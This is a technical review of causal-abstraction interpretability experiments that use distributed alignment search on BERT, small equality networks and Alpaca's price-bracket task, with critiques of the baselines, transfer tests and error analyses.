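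The network was BERT, with 12 layers and 768 units at each position in the text. Geiger and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 examples until it made no mistakes. They searched only the activity at a marker that BERT adds to the text, because BERT's answer comes from that position. As in hierarchical equality, changing either variable always changes the answer, so a swap with no effect scores 0.50 if the trials are balanced. The ranges below cover blocks of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

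| What the high-level model represents | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word entailment | 0.65–0.67 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Word entailment only | 0.88–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.88–0.89 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Identity of one word, inside the entailment subspace | – | 0.97–0.98 | – |

The joint test reaches 1.00 at layer 9 with 256 dimensions per variable, while the nearest alignment with whole units reaches 0.51. The paper also reports scores for a search over groups of units, but they can't be used for comparison because all nine are identical to those in its equality table, almost certainly through a copying error.

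At layer 7 the joint score is only about 0.66, even though word entailment alone scores around 0.9. Perhaps the negation has not yet reached the marker in usable form, since a layer with only one usable variable could score about 0.67, as with the equalities. The paper does not test negation alone, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The decomposition test scores 0.97 to 0.98 at layer 9, so Geiger and colleagues describe the entailment subspace as a data structure holding two words, with no separate encoding of the relation between them. The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest, because they scored the alignments on the training trials. A rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 independent angles, and the joint model had only 24,000 trials, so the perfect score could partly reflect memorisation. Memorisation is less of a concern for the decomposition test with the 64-dimensional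 block, which still scores 0.97 even though the second rotation has only 2,016 angles for 10,000 trials.

A bigger problem is that copying the source's verdict into the base often gives the same answer as copying the source's word. According to the paper's appendix, the swap replaces the word in the second sentence (the first, according to the main text), and the new word has to be more general or more specific than the word it is paired with. A general word tends to be the more general one in both the source pair and the new pair. Suppose the base pair is dog and poodle, and the source pair is cat and animal. Moving "animal" into the base gives dog and animal, and "dog" entails "animal". But "cat" entails "animal" too, so a subspace that carried only the source's verdict would produce the same right answer.

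A trial can separate the two only if it includes a word of intermediate generality. For example, if the base's first word is "poodle" and the source pair is "animal" and "dog", copying the source's verdict gives "does not entail", whereas moving "dog" next to "poodle" should give "entails". Geiger and colleagues don't report how many trials were like this, or what score copying the verdict alone would have achieved. Copying the verdict would work much less well for hierarchical equality, because whether w matched its partner in the source is a poor guide to whether it matches a different partner in the base. Some of the contrast between 0.97 and 0.50 may therefore come from the data rather than the networks.

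Even if the 0.97 is genuine, it would establish only half of the claim, because the test replaces one word and leaves everything else in place. The other word could be stored elsewhere in the layer.

### How much the failed search rules out

On hierarchical equality, the decomposition test had little chance of succeeding, because DAS had already failed to find the first object when it searched all of layer 1, which contains the left block. Searching only the left block was easier because there were fewer directions to choose from, but it was hardly an independent test.

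DAS also missed a better rotation in BERT. The decomposition test found 64 dimensions within a 128-dimensional entailment block that scored 0.97 for word identity, while the search over the whole layer reached only 0.94 with 64 dimensions. That gap is small, and a search that scored 0.50 despite a usable copy of w would have missed by far more. Still, the second search in the equality network might have failed for the same reasons as the first, and both could find only what a rotation can separate.

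The failure at layer 1 suggests that the first layer has changed how the network represents the pair. Replacing w at the input gives another ordinary input, so the first-object model would score about 100% there.

The joint test scored 0.88 with only one dimension per equality, which is the best evidence that the block isn't a plain copy of the objects. In Sutter and colleagues' version of the task, each object is a list of four numbers. The remaining layers couldn't plausibly unpack two such lists from a single coordinate, but one coordinate can hold a summary of the pair, such as the total difference between the objects.

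A summary of this kind fits the results better than a strict verdict. A strict verdict would have to jump from "equal" to "unequal" as soon as the objects differed at all. Layer 1 computes weighted sums of the inputs and sets negative results to zero, so a tiny change in w can produce only a tiny change in the layer. The left block more likely holds a graded measure of difference that the later layers treat as "equal" when it is close enough to zero. The decomposition test can't distinguish this measure from an abstract relation. In the small hand-built network, the test would find no part carrying w, because the layer holds only differences.

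### Information that is present but not used

Geiger and colleagues also describe the relations as entirely abstracted from the objects, which would mean that the representation contains no information about the objects themselves. Sutter and colleagues have evidence that some of this information survives. They checked 1,280,000 inputs and found that no two produced the same activity.

A layer that held only verdicts, or only differences, would fail this check badly, because every input of the form AABB would produce the same pattern (all zeros, in the hand-built networks). If each equality holds half the time, a quarter of the inputs have this form. The trained network must therefore keep some information about the objects even when both pairs match.

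The first layer still separates inputs that have the same equalities, but much less than it separates inputs whose equalities differ. At the input, the smallest distance between two examples with different equalities is about twice the smallest distance between two with the same equalities (0.16 against 0.085). At layer 1, this ratio rises to about 19.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to match the first-object model using non-linear alignment maps, but the score stayed near 0.50 on new trials. A map trained on 1,280,000 trials did not exceed 0.55 even on those trials, while a map trained on only 1,000 scored over 0.99 on its training trials. They infer that the hidden activity seems to encode the first object's identity, and that their map lacked the capacity to extract it in general. It is reasonable to infer that the identity is present, but the uniqueness check supports this better than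 the 0.99 score does, because a flexible map can memorise 1,000 trials whenever the activity patterns are distinct, without finding any general code for w.

This is consistent with the failed searches, because a layer can contain information that later layers don't use in the way the first-object model describes. Suppose we add a unit to the hand-built network that copies the first number of w but has no connections to later layers. That number could be read from the layer perfectly, but swapping the unit's value wouldn't change the output, because the network doesn't use the unit to compare w with x. The first-object model is right only if later layers take w from this layer and compare it with x. The scores near 0.50 count against that, and the uniqueness check shows only that the layer retains some information about the objects.

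Geiger and colleagues (2025) favour describing internal states by their causal role, which covers both what causes a state and what it affects. By that standard, the left equality describes the matched block better than the first object, w, does, even if someone could work out w from the same activity. But "entirely abstracted" is too strong, because the swaps support only the narrower claim that later layers use the block to tell equal pairs from unequal ones.

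One could test this without another search by taking two inputs whose left pairs are both equal, such as AABB and CCBB, and exchanging an arbitrary half of the left block between them. If the block records whether the left pair is equal, or the difference between its two objects, both inputs have nearly the same pattern there and the answer should stay True. If it records the two objects themselves, most such exchanges would mix A with C unevenly and turn an equal pair into an unequal one. A failure couldn't be explained by an optimiser missing the right directions, because this test doesn't use one.

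Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, had more success finding the separate objects. They studied vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The tasks were a picture version of hierarchical equality and a simpler task with one pair of shapes. In the early layers of a model pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, DAS found separate subspaces for an object's shape and its colour. Changing the colour encoded for one object to match the other's could switch the answer from "different" to "same". On the picture version of hierarchical equality, the model's attention, which moves information between patches, was concentrated first within objects, then between the two objects of a pair, and then between pairs.

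Lepori and colleagues used these subspaces to test how general the comparison was. On the simpler task, they put the same invented colour or shape into both objects, which a fully general comparison should judge to be "same". This worked well in early layers when they made the invented values by adding values the model had produced for real images, and less well when they interpolated between those values. It failed for random values.

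## Does Alpaca check the two price limits separately?

The equality networks had at most 32 units per layer, and Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on the entailment task before testing it. *Interpretability at Scale* applied the same kind of test to Alpaca, a much larger model that had not been trained for the task it was tested on. Alpaca is a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA with extra training in following written instructions.

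### The task and four ways to do it

Each prompt tells Alpaca to answer "Yes" if a price falls inside a bracket, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and "No" if it doesn't, and then gives the price. If the price is 3.50 dollars, the correct answer is "Yes". The experimenters drew the numbers at random from 0.00 to 9.99. They kept the two limits 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider brackets. It answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

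The task is simple because the method needs a model that usually gets the answer right. The experimenters tried mathematics, logic and other problems on several public models from 2023, and mostly struggled to find multi-step tasks that the models could do.

They compared four high-level models, each of which always gives the correct answer.

| High-level model | Variables the test swaps | Best IIA |
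|---|---|---|
| Left limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Both limits | Whether the price is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the bracket | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits together, as one value | 0.72 |

The left-limit model has only one intermediate variable and checks the upper limit in its final step, so it would match a network that never represents the upper check separately. Only the both-limits model can be used to test whether Alpaca checks the two limits separately.

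The mid-point model instead compares the price with the middle of the bracket. For a bracket of 3.00 to 8.00, the mid-point is 5.50 and half the width is 2.50, so the answer is "Yes" if the price is within 2.50 of 5.50. The bracket-identity model carries the two limits forward as a unit and compares the price with them at the end.

All four models give the same answer to every ordinary prompt, but they predict different results for swaps. Suppose the base has a bracket of 3.00 to 8.00 and a price of 1.00, and the source has a bracket of 0.00 to 5.00, with a mid-point of 2.50. If the source's mid-point replaces the base's in the mid-point model, the price is only 1.50 away from it, and the answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

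### Learning how many dimensions each variable needs

Alpaca processes its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Each of its 32 layers holds 4,096 numbers for every token. With ordinary DAS, trying every possible width for a variable would require thousands of searches at each site, and trying only a few widths could miss a good one.

Boundless DAS learns the widths along with the rotation. The rotated coordinates form a numbered row, and movable boundaries divide the row into blocks. Gradient descent cannot move a sharp boundary, because a small shift changes nothing until the boundary passes the next coordinate. Boundless DAS therefore starts with blurred boundaries, so that a swap replaces some coordinates only partly. The share of coordinate k that comes from the source for variable j is

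$$M_{j,k}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\right)$$

where b with subscripts j and j+1 marks the two ends of the block, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The temperature β sets the amount of blur. The new activity is then a weighted mixture of base and source:

$$h^{*}=R^{-1}\Big(\big(1-\textstyle\sum_j M_j\big)\odot R\,h(b)+\sum_j M_j\odot R\,h(s_j)\Big)$$

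Here R is the rotation, as before, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate.

During training the temperature falls from 50 to 0.1. If a block runs from 0 to 400, then at a temperature of 50, coordinate 390 gets about 55% of its value from the source, and coordinate 410, just outside the block, gets about 45%. Because both contribute to the result, training can widen or narrow the block according to which would help. At 0.1 the shares are practically 100% and 0%. For scoring, the experimenters round every share to 0 or 1, so the final test is an ordinary swap of whole blocks.

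The training objective in the paper counts only mismatched answers, so it does not directly favor small blocks. The code in a later tutorial, *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), adds a penalty that grows with the block's width. In some runs the block shrank to nothing, which the experimenters counted as a failure to find the variable. In the successful runs among a sample of 100, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the dimensions (roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096). The IIA stayed steady while the blocks shrank, so a few hundred dimensions are enough. Fewer might also be enough, since the final width depends on the strength of the penalty and the length of training. For simplicity, the experimenters gave both variables in the joint test the same width.

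The rotation has about 8.4 million independent angles, and the search fitted it to 20,000 examples. Unlike the scores in the original DAS paper, the scores here come from 1,000 examples kept out of training, so memorising the training examples can't explain them. Each score is the best of three runs of the search.

### A swap that turns two "No" answers into a "Yes"

Suppose both prompts have a bracket of 3.00 to 8.00. The base price is 1.00, which is below the lower limit, and the source price is 9.00, which is above the upper limit, so the correct answer to each is "No". In the both-limits model, taking the left check from the source changes it from failed to passed. The right check keeps its value from the base, which is also a pass because 1.00 is below 8.00. The model therefore outputs "Yes".

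If the swapped block held Alpaca's final answer, the swap would bring over a "No". If it held the price, Alpaca would compare 9.00 with the bracket and again answer "No". If it held nothing relevant, the base's "No" would remain. Alpaca would answer "Yes" only if the block held the result of the lower check but not the result of the upper one.

Such pairs are uncommon unless someone selects for them. If prices are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and this bracket is fixed, 30% of prices fall below the bracket, 50% inside it and 20% above it. The table lists every combination for a swap of the left check. Its last column uses the sampling code from a follow-up notebook in *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms* (Wu, Du and Pimentel, 2023). That code first chooses the predicted answer, "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and then picks at random among the combinations that lead to it.

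| Base price | Source price | Predicted after the swap | Base's own answer | Source's own answer | Share, even prices | Share, notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below | Below | No | No | No | 9% | 10% |
| Below | Inside | Yes | No | Yes | 15% | 12.5% |
| Below | Above | Yes | No | No | 6% | 12.5% |
| Inside | Below | No | Yes | No | 15% | 10% |
| Inside | Inside | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25% | 12.5% |
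| Inside | Above | Yes | Yes | No | 10% | 12.5% |
| Above | Below | No | No | No | 6% | 10% |
| Above | Inside | No | No | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| Above | Above | No | No | No | 4% | 10% |

For a single illustrative bracket with evenly spread prices, these rows give a change-nothing score of 0.64 and an answer-only score of 0.74. The experiment varied the bracket, and its own sampling gives different baselines. In the notebook's sampling, for example, both scores are 0.65.

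All these baselines assume a network that never makes mistakes. If a network gets 15% of prompts wrong regardless of the price, the change-nothing score in the notebook's sampling drops from 0.65 to about 0.61. One cell in the notebook also appears to test this baseline by accident. It trains a rotation for token 78 but scores it at token 75, where there is no reason for it to work. The score was 0.64, about what a swap with no effect would get.

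### How much the scores for the limit checks establish

If prices were spread evenly, a site could fail every informative trial (base below, source above) and still score 0.94, so an IIA of 0.90 would be weak evidence for a separate lower check. The notebook's sampling doubles the share of these trials to 12.5%, so a site that failed them all could score at most 0.875. A score of 0.90 means that 10% of all trials failed, so at least a fifth of the informative ones succeeded.

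That is a low bar, but Wu's tutorial clears a much higher one. It repeats the left-limit test at layer 15 and reaches 0.96 on 1,000 new examples. With failures in only 4% of trials, at least about two-thirds of the informative ones must have worked. (This assumes that the tutorial sampled its trials as the follow-up notebook does.)

A stronger alternative explanation is that the block carries the source's final answer, but Alpaca still applies the base's upper check afterwards. The swap would then give the wrong answer only when the source price is above its bracket and the base price isn't. This alternative would score 0.84 with evenly spread prices and 0.75 with the notebook's sampling, and the left-limit scores are higher than both.

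A site with only one good variable could come close to the both-limits score of 0.86. If the experimenters chose at random which check to swap, as the notebook's code is built to do, half the trials should swap the left check and half the right. A site with a perfect left check and a useless right one would then score about 0.83 in a network that makes no mistakes. In Alpaca, though, the left check reached only 0.90 when tested alone. If it did no better in the joint test, the trials that swapped the right check must have averaged at least 0.82. This is well above the 0.65 expected from a useless check, so the right check appears to be usable too.

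The paper doesn't give a separate score for the informative trials. If all of them had failed in the joint test, the remaining trials would have had to succeed 98% of the time to bring the total to 0.86. That would be surprising in a model with 85% accuracy, but scoring the informative trials directly would be better than inferring their success from the total.

A score of 0.86 is also not close to a perfect match. Alpaca's own mistakes explain little of the shortfall, since restricting the test to prompts that Alpaca answers correctly raised the best score only to 0.88. Even on those prompts, the two-check model mispredicted the result of a swap in about one trial in eight. Some of these failures may occur because the search missed the best rotation, and others may come from steps that the high-level model leaves out.

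### Why IIA can exceed task accuracy

The left-limit score of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. The same thing happened in Wu's tutorial, where the IIA was 0.96 and the model's accuracy was 0.92. This looks odd because the high-level model is always right and Alpaca isn't.

The explanation is that a swap can correct a mistake. Suppose the bracket is 3.00 to 8.00, the base price is 3.05, and Alpaca wrongly answers "No" because it misjudges a price so close to the lower limit. The source price is 6.00, well above that limit, and the high-level model predicts "Yes" after the swap. If the left block now holds the clear pass from the source, Alpaca will probably answer "Yes" too, and the trial counts as a success even though Alpaca got the base prompt wrong. *Interpretability at Scale* briefly gives a similar reason, that the swap sometimes puts the model in a better state.

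The trials also aren't a random sample of ordinary prompts. In the notebook's sampling, for example, the base and the source both lie above the bracket in 10% of the trials. If Alpaca is more accurate in some regions than in others, the mix of trials alone can move the IIA above or below its accuracy on ordinary prompts.

Reporting the highest scores also tends to inflate them slightly. The published figures are the highest among dozens of combinations of layer and token, and the score for each combination is the best of three runs. With 1,000 test examples, chance alone moves a score by about 0.01 in either direction. The inflation could account for the gap between 0.85 and 0.86, but hardly for the gap between 0.85 and 0.90.

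So task accuracy isn't a true upper limit. The paper treats a score of 0.85 or higher as a sign of a highly accurate hypothesis, and an early project page, Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), describes rescaling the results so that a dummy classifier gets 0 and task accuracy gets 1. This helps compare hypotheses with different baselines, but a hypothesis can reach 1 on this scale and still fail on many trials, as the both-limits model does.

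### What the scores of 0.70 and 0.72 rule out

The paper's lower reference score, which comes from swapping randomly chosen directions, is about 0.50 for the two limit models and 0.60 for the other two. On a scale where 0 is this reference score and 1 is task accuracy, the left limit scores 1.14, both limits 1.03, bracket identity 0.48 and mid-point distance 0.40. The two limit models score clearly higher, but the result for bracket identity is too high to dismiss as noise.

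A middling score can mean that a hypothesis is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a case of the second kind in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained the language model GPT-2 small to judge statements of the form "(A and B) or C", where each part is true half the time. At one site, an alignment with the final answer scored about 0.78. They linked two inputs whenever swaps between them worked in both directions, and searched for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. In most of this group "A and B" was false, so the final answer was the same as C, and the site tracked only C.

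The 0.72 for bracket identity could have a similar source. For example, a block that carried only the lower limit would give the right result whenever the upper limit made no difference. Sorting the swaps in the same way would show whether the successful ones share such a property. There could also be a systematic exception behind the 0.90 for the left limit, such as prices very close to the limit, but the higher score leaves far less room for one.

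The low scores are also weaker evidence than the high ones because of where the experimenters looked. They searched the tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, plus one token just before the price as a control, but the bracket comes earlier. A network that used the bracket's mid-point could compute it while reading the instruction, store it at those earlier tokens, and look it up when it reached the price. The later tokens might then hold the price's distance from the mid-point rather than the mid-point itself. Swapping the mid-point at those later tokens would fail even though the network had used it.

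The same is true of bracket identity. Alpaca's attention can fetch the two limits from the instruction at any later token, so there is little need to carry a copy forward. If the experimenters had swapped the limits' tokens at the input, bracket identity would have scored about as high as Alpaca's ordinary accuracy, because the result would have been an ordinary prompt with a different bracket. The low scores count against the narrower idea that Alpaca holds the bracket or its mid-point in one swappable block after the price begins. The Stanford researchers list this as a general limitation of the method, which can rank proposed alignments but gives no conclusive answer about the ones that fail.

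The follow-up notebook reports 0.68 for bracket identity, as a check that the wrong model scores poorly. This score adds no evidence, because the code trains the rotation at the last token but scores it at token 75, the same mismatch as before.

### Where the two checks appear

The prompt in the follow-up notebook has 82 tokens, numbered 0 to 81. In the paper's results, the limit checks match best in two regions, the lower layers shortly after the price and the upper layers at the end of the prompt, just before Alpaca answers. In the first region, the both-limits model scores 0.83 at layer 10 and token 75, one or two tokens after the price's last digit. Scores drop sharply between the two regions, at tokens 76 to 79.

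According to the paper's interpretation, Alpaca finishes both checks around layer 10 and token 75, and later copies the results to the last token. The gap between tokens 75 and 81 fits this account, because attention can move information directly from one to the other. Layer 10 is only approximate. The experimenters tested every fifth layer from 0 to 30, so the checks could be ready several layers before the first tested layer where they show up well.

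For hierarchical equality, the match had to fail at the last hidden layer, because no weighted sum can compute whether two separate results agree. The last step of the price task is to determine whether both checks passed, and a weighted sum can do that. Each passed check adds to the lead of "Yes" over "No", and the lead becomes positive only when both have passed. The two checks can therefore stay separate and swappable almost to the end of the network.

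Alpaca has good alignments at several places, so it isn't obvious which one it relies on. Wu and colleagues tested this for the left check at layer 15, using tokens 75 and 80. When they gave the tokens values from two sources with opposite results for the lower limit, the answer tended to follow the earlier token. They add that more tests are needed to know whether this holds in general.

The win for token 75 does not establish that it is the real location and token 80 a spare copy. In Wu's tutorial, swapping at token 80 alone reached 0.96, although token 75 kept the base's value. A swap at token 80 can therefore override what Alpaca computed at token 75, yet it loses to a swap at token 75. One possible reason is that each rotation learned to overcome the base's natural activity at the other site, and the rotation for token 75 does so more strongly. If so, the contest measures the relative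 strength of two learned swaps and is weaker evidence of how Alpaca weighs the two sites without intervention.

### What one source per trial leaves untested

In the DAS paper's equality experiments, some trials swapped both variables at once, each from a different source. The price experiment used a single source per trial and varied which check it swapped. (Swapping both checks from the same source would be pointless, because together they determine the source's answer.)

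These trials still test much of the joint claim, because swapping the left check succeeds only if the right check still works. But single swaps can miss a network's reliance on a third quantity outside the high-level model, as the three-unit conjunction network showed.

In the price task, the third quantity could be on when the price is below the lower limit. Suppose the network treats the upper check as passed whenever this quantity is on. This shortcut causes no errors on ordinary prompts, since a price below the lower limit is always below the upper one.

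Single swaps don't reveal it either. The third quantity is on only when the base price is too low. Replacing the left check then gives the right answer, because the base price passes the upper check. Replacing the right check makes no difference, because the failed lower check already forces a "No".

Now suppose both checks are replaced with values from other prices. The base price is 1.00, the lower check comes from a price of 9.00, and the upper check comes from a price of 9.50. The 9.00 price passes the lower check and the 9.50 price fails the upper one, so the high-level model outputs "No". The network still has its third quantity switched on from the base, ignores the failed upper check and outputs "Yes". Such a network would still score 100% on the kind of trials the price experiment used.

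The untested part is smaller than it would be for two unrelated conditions, because a price can never fail both limits. A price outside the bracket fails exactly one, so a single swap is always enough to produce a "Yes". If a double swap reverses both checks, the predicted answer is always "No", because a price that failed one limit now fails the other, and a price inside the bracket now fails both. Double swaps would therefore mainly catch a network that outputs "Yes" too often.

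Even a single swap can produce a state that no prompt could. If the base price is 9.00 and the left check comes from a price of 1.00, the network's state represents a price that is both too high and too low. This combination makes up 10% of left-check trials in the notebook's sampling. A "No" in these trials is weak evidence, because the base already gave that answer and the network may be responding to a pattern that never occurs in normal use.

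*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* measured how far swaps of this kind take the model from its natural activity, using a notebook version of the price experiment. The difference between swapped and natural activity was larger than the difference between two sets of natural activity. The researchers then retrained the alignment, penalising the distance between the swapped activity and the average natural activity on inputs where the variables had the intended values. With a small penalty, the swapped activity moved closer to the natural activity and the IIA stayed as high as before.

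The good scores therefore don't depend on the full amount of drift in the original method, although some drift remained. This remedy also can't cover every swap in the two-check model, because there are no natural examples to average for a price that is both below the lower limit and above the upper one.

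## Do the price-limit alignments carry over to new brackets, wordings and mistakes?

The scores for Alpaca's two limit checks come from examples kept out of training, but those examples all follow one prompt template. A rotation with 8.4 million independent angles could fit that template and fail on others. If a block holds the true-or-false result of the lower check, swapping it should have the same effect when the limits change, when the prompt contains an unrelated sentence, or when the answer is "True" instead of "Yes".

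*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which also applies DAS to language models, uses the same argument to treat transfer as evidence: a subspace that only met the training objective would not be expected to work on another type of problem.

*Interpretability at Scale* reports three transfer tests on Alpaca, and also scores the alignment separately on prompts that Alpaca answers correctly and wrongly.

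| Test | High-level model | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 | Left limit | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New bracket, 2.51 to 5.51 | Left limit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Twenty irrelevant prefixes | Both limits | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True/False" for "Yes/No" | Both limits | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Correctly answered prompts only | Both limits | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
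| Wrongly answered prompts only | Both limits | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Each map is a grid of IIAs for every tested combination of layer and token. The last column gives the correlation between each new map and the original map for the same high-level model. A correlation of 1 means that you can turn one map into the other by multiplying every IIA by the same positive number and adding a constant. A high correlation is evidence that the same sites do relatively well in both maps, but the IIAs could still be lower overall in the new one.

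### A bracket the rotation never saw

For the first test, the researchers retrained the left-limit rotation on prompts that all used the bracket 5.49 to 8.49. They then froze the rotation and scored it on prompts with the bracket 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.95, about the same as on the training bracket.

The original experiment already involved new brackets, since its 20,000 training examples contained at most 40,000 of the about 250,000 possible ones. But training on many brackets forces the rotation to work across different limits. With a single training bracket, "above the lower limit" and "above 5.49" are the same thing, so a block that held either would do equally well in training.

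The new bracket distinguishes the two because 5.49 is almost exactly its upper limit. Suppose the base price is 1.00 and the source price is 4.00. The source passes the lower check and the base fails it, so the high-level model predicts that the swap will change "No" to "Yes". Both prices are below 5.49, so a block that recorded only whether the price was above 5.49 would hold the same value for both, and the answer would stay "No". Such a block would also fail if the two prices were exchanged. With the sampling in the follow-up notebook by Wu and colleagues, these two kinds of trial make up 22.5% of the total, so the block could score only about 0.78.

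The score of 0.95 rules that out. Again assuming the notebook's sampling, it also means that at least three-fifths of the most informative trials, those with a base price below the bracket and a source price above it, succeeded. The score doesn't show an improvement on the original 0.90, though, because Alpaca makes fewer mistakes with these two brackets than with random ones.

This is good evidence that the lower check doesn't depend on particular numbers, but it comes from one pair of brackets, both 3.00 dollars wide. It also can't distinguish a true-or-false value from a graded one, since a block that held the margin by which the price exceeds the lower limit could carry over just as well. The upper check had no equivalent test.

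### Irrelevant sentences and new answer words

The other two transfer tests used the both-limits model. In one, the researchers began the prompt with a short sentence written by GPT-4, such as "Beans in my boots?" or "Koalas start each day with a long nap." Across twenty of these prefixes, the best IIA was 0.83, compared with 0.86 originally, and the map hardly changed.

Adding a prefix is a fairly mild test, because it shifts the prompt by a few tokens but leaves the task, the wording of the instruction and the distances between its tokens unchanged. The test still rules out an alignment that works only when the prompt opens in a particular way. Not every alignment passes, since one found in a LLaMA model with random weights fell to 0% on all of the paper's robustness checks.

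Changing the answer words is a harder test. The rotation was learned on prompts that ask for "Yes" or "No", but the new instruction asks for "True" or "False". A block that worked by making "Yes" more likely would fail here, because "Yes" is wrong whatever the price. The best IIA was again 0.83, so the block at the best site can't just be carrying the old answer word.

The correlation with the original map is lower in this test, at 0.87. It rises to 0.92 when the researchers leave out the top three tested layers (20, 25 and 30) at the last token, where the scores dropped. They attribute the drop to Alpaca combining its working values with the answer words only near the output. This fits the earlier evidence that Alpaca finishes the checks in the middle layers. But 0.92 is still well below the 0.99 for the prefixes, so the top layers don't account for all of the difference.

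A score of 0.83 on the both-limits model leaves some doubt about whether both checks carried over, because a site where only the left check works could also reach it. If the left check did no better than its original 0.90, the right check must have averaged at least 0.76. If the left check reached 0.96, as in Wu's tutorial, the right check could have averaged just 0.70, which is close to the 0.65 or so expected from a useless check. Separate scores for the two checks would settle this, but the paper gives only the combined figure.

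All of these tests also stay close to the original task. A harder test would ask Alpaca to say yes if the price is *outside* the bracket. The two checks would be the same, but Alpaca would have to combine them differently, so a block that held a check should still work, while a block that held something closer to the answer should not.

### Prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly

The researchers also scored the both-limits alignment on 1,000 examples that Alpaca gets wrong. The best IIA was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on prompts Alpaca gets right. Weighted by Alpaca's 85% accuracy, the two scores average about 0.85, close to the original 0.86. At these rates, roughly 70% of the failed swaps would occur on prompts that Alpaca answers correctly.

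*Interpretability at Scale* compares the score of 0.71 with Alpaca's accuracy on these examples, which is zero by design. Because the score is much higher and the map still resembles the original, the researchers suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism here and narrowly misses the correct answer.

A swap with no effect would score about 0.35 here, so zero is the wrong baseline. When Alpaca's answer to the base is wrong, such a swap leaves the wrong answer in place. Because there are only two answers to choose from, that counts as a success whenever the high-level model predicts that the swap should change the correct answer, which happens in 35% of trials in the notebook's sampling. (The baseline would be somewhat lower if some of Alpaca's mistakes were words other than "Yes" and "No", which the notebook's scoring code also counts as wrong.) A site that made Alpaca answer "Yes" or "No"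 at random would score 0.50. The result of 0.71 is higher than both, but by much less than the comparison with zero suggests.

The correlation of 0.84 is also weaker support than it looks. Sites where a swap has no effect will score lower than the good sites on both sets of prompts, and this alone makes the two maps similar. The correlation shows that mostly the same sites influence the answer when Alpaca is wrong, but they could do so even if Alpaca hadn't computed the checks in the usual way.

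We can test the narrow-miss explanation more directly by calculating the score it predicts. Suppose Alpaca always runs both checks, and its only error is misjudging one of them on the base, for example by treating 3.05 as below 3.00. The trial succeeds if the swap replaces the misjudged check, because the source supplies a correct value. If the swap replaces the other check, the error remains and usually makes the answer wrong. The predicted success rates below assume the notebook's sampling for the left check, its mirror image for the right, and sources that Alpaca judges correctly.

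| Base price | Swap replaces the misjudged check | Swap replaces the other check | All swaps | A swap with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the bracket | 100% | 29% | 64% | 29% |
| Outside the bracket | 100% | 33% | 69% | 38% |

The explanation predicts an overall score between 0.64 and 0.69. The observed score is 0.71, which is encouraging, but the agreement is looser than it looks. The alignment fails in 12% of trials even on prompts that Alpaca gets right, so the prediction should be lower. The observed score is also the highest among many sites, which inflates it slightly. If Alpaca had misjudged some of the sources too, the prediction would fall further.

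Other explanations could produce a similar total. For example, a learned swap might be strong enough to override whatever Alpaca had computed, including a mistake that had nothing to do with either check. The two middle columns of the table would be the best evidence. If the narrow-miss explanation is right, swaps should nearly always succeed when they replace the misjudged check and fail about two-thirds of the time when they replace the other one.

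A more basic problem with using this high-level model to study mistakes is that it never makes any, so it disagrees with Alpaca on all 1,000 of these examples before any swap takes place. Even if Alpaca does run two checks, the model can't predict which prompts Alpaca will get wrong. *Interpretability at Scale* acknowledges this, noting that IIA could reach 100% despite poor task accuracy if the high-level model explained the network's errors. It leaves modelling those errors to future work.

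One way to do this is to write a high-level model with a faulty check, such as one that passes a price only if it exceeds the lower limit by at least ten cents. If that model predicted both Alpaca's wrong answers and the results of swaps, the narrow-miss explanation would be much more convincing. Alpaca might instead use a method that usually agrees with the two checks, such as comparing only the whole dollars. In that case, most of its mistakes should involve a price and a limit with the same number of dollars, including pairs as far apart as 3.10 and 3.90.

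*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* takes the second approach on a related task, comparing quantities that have units. It first identifies two cues that seemed to guide the models' choices, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and then uses DAS to check that changing these cues inside the models steered the answers. A description based on such cues can give wrong answers, so it can be compared with a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

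### Later reruns of the price task

No study published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have repeated the price task on a different language model. The reruns all use the same 7-billion-parameter model or an equivalent instruction-tuned LLaMA. Wu's tutorial, the follow-up notebook and the rerun in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* test only the left limit. That paper reused the tutorial to keep swapped activity closer to natural activity.

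That rerun did not test whether the corrected alignment transfers better to new brackets or wordings, but an experiment on artificial data in the same paper suggests that it might. The researchers generated activity patterns of 18 numbers, two of which determined the pattern's class, and trained small networks to identify the class. They learned an alignment on one group of classes and scored it on another group with different spacing. Across 30 alignments, those whose swaps had produced activity further from natural activity during training transferred less well, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer scores. It is not known whether the same holds in a language model.

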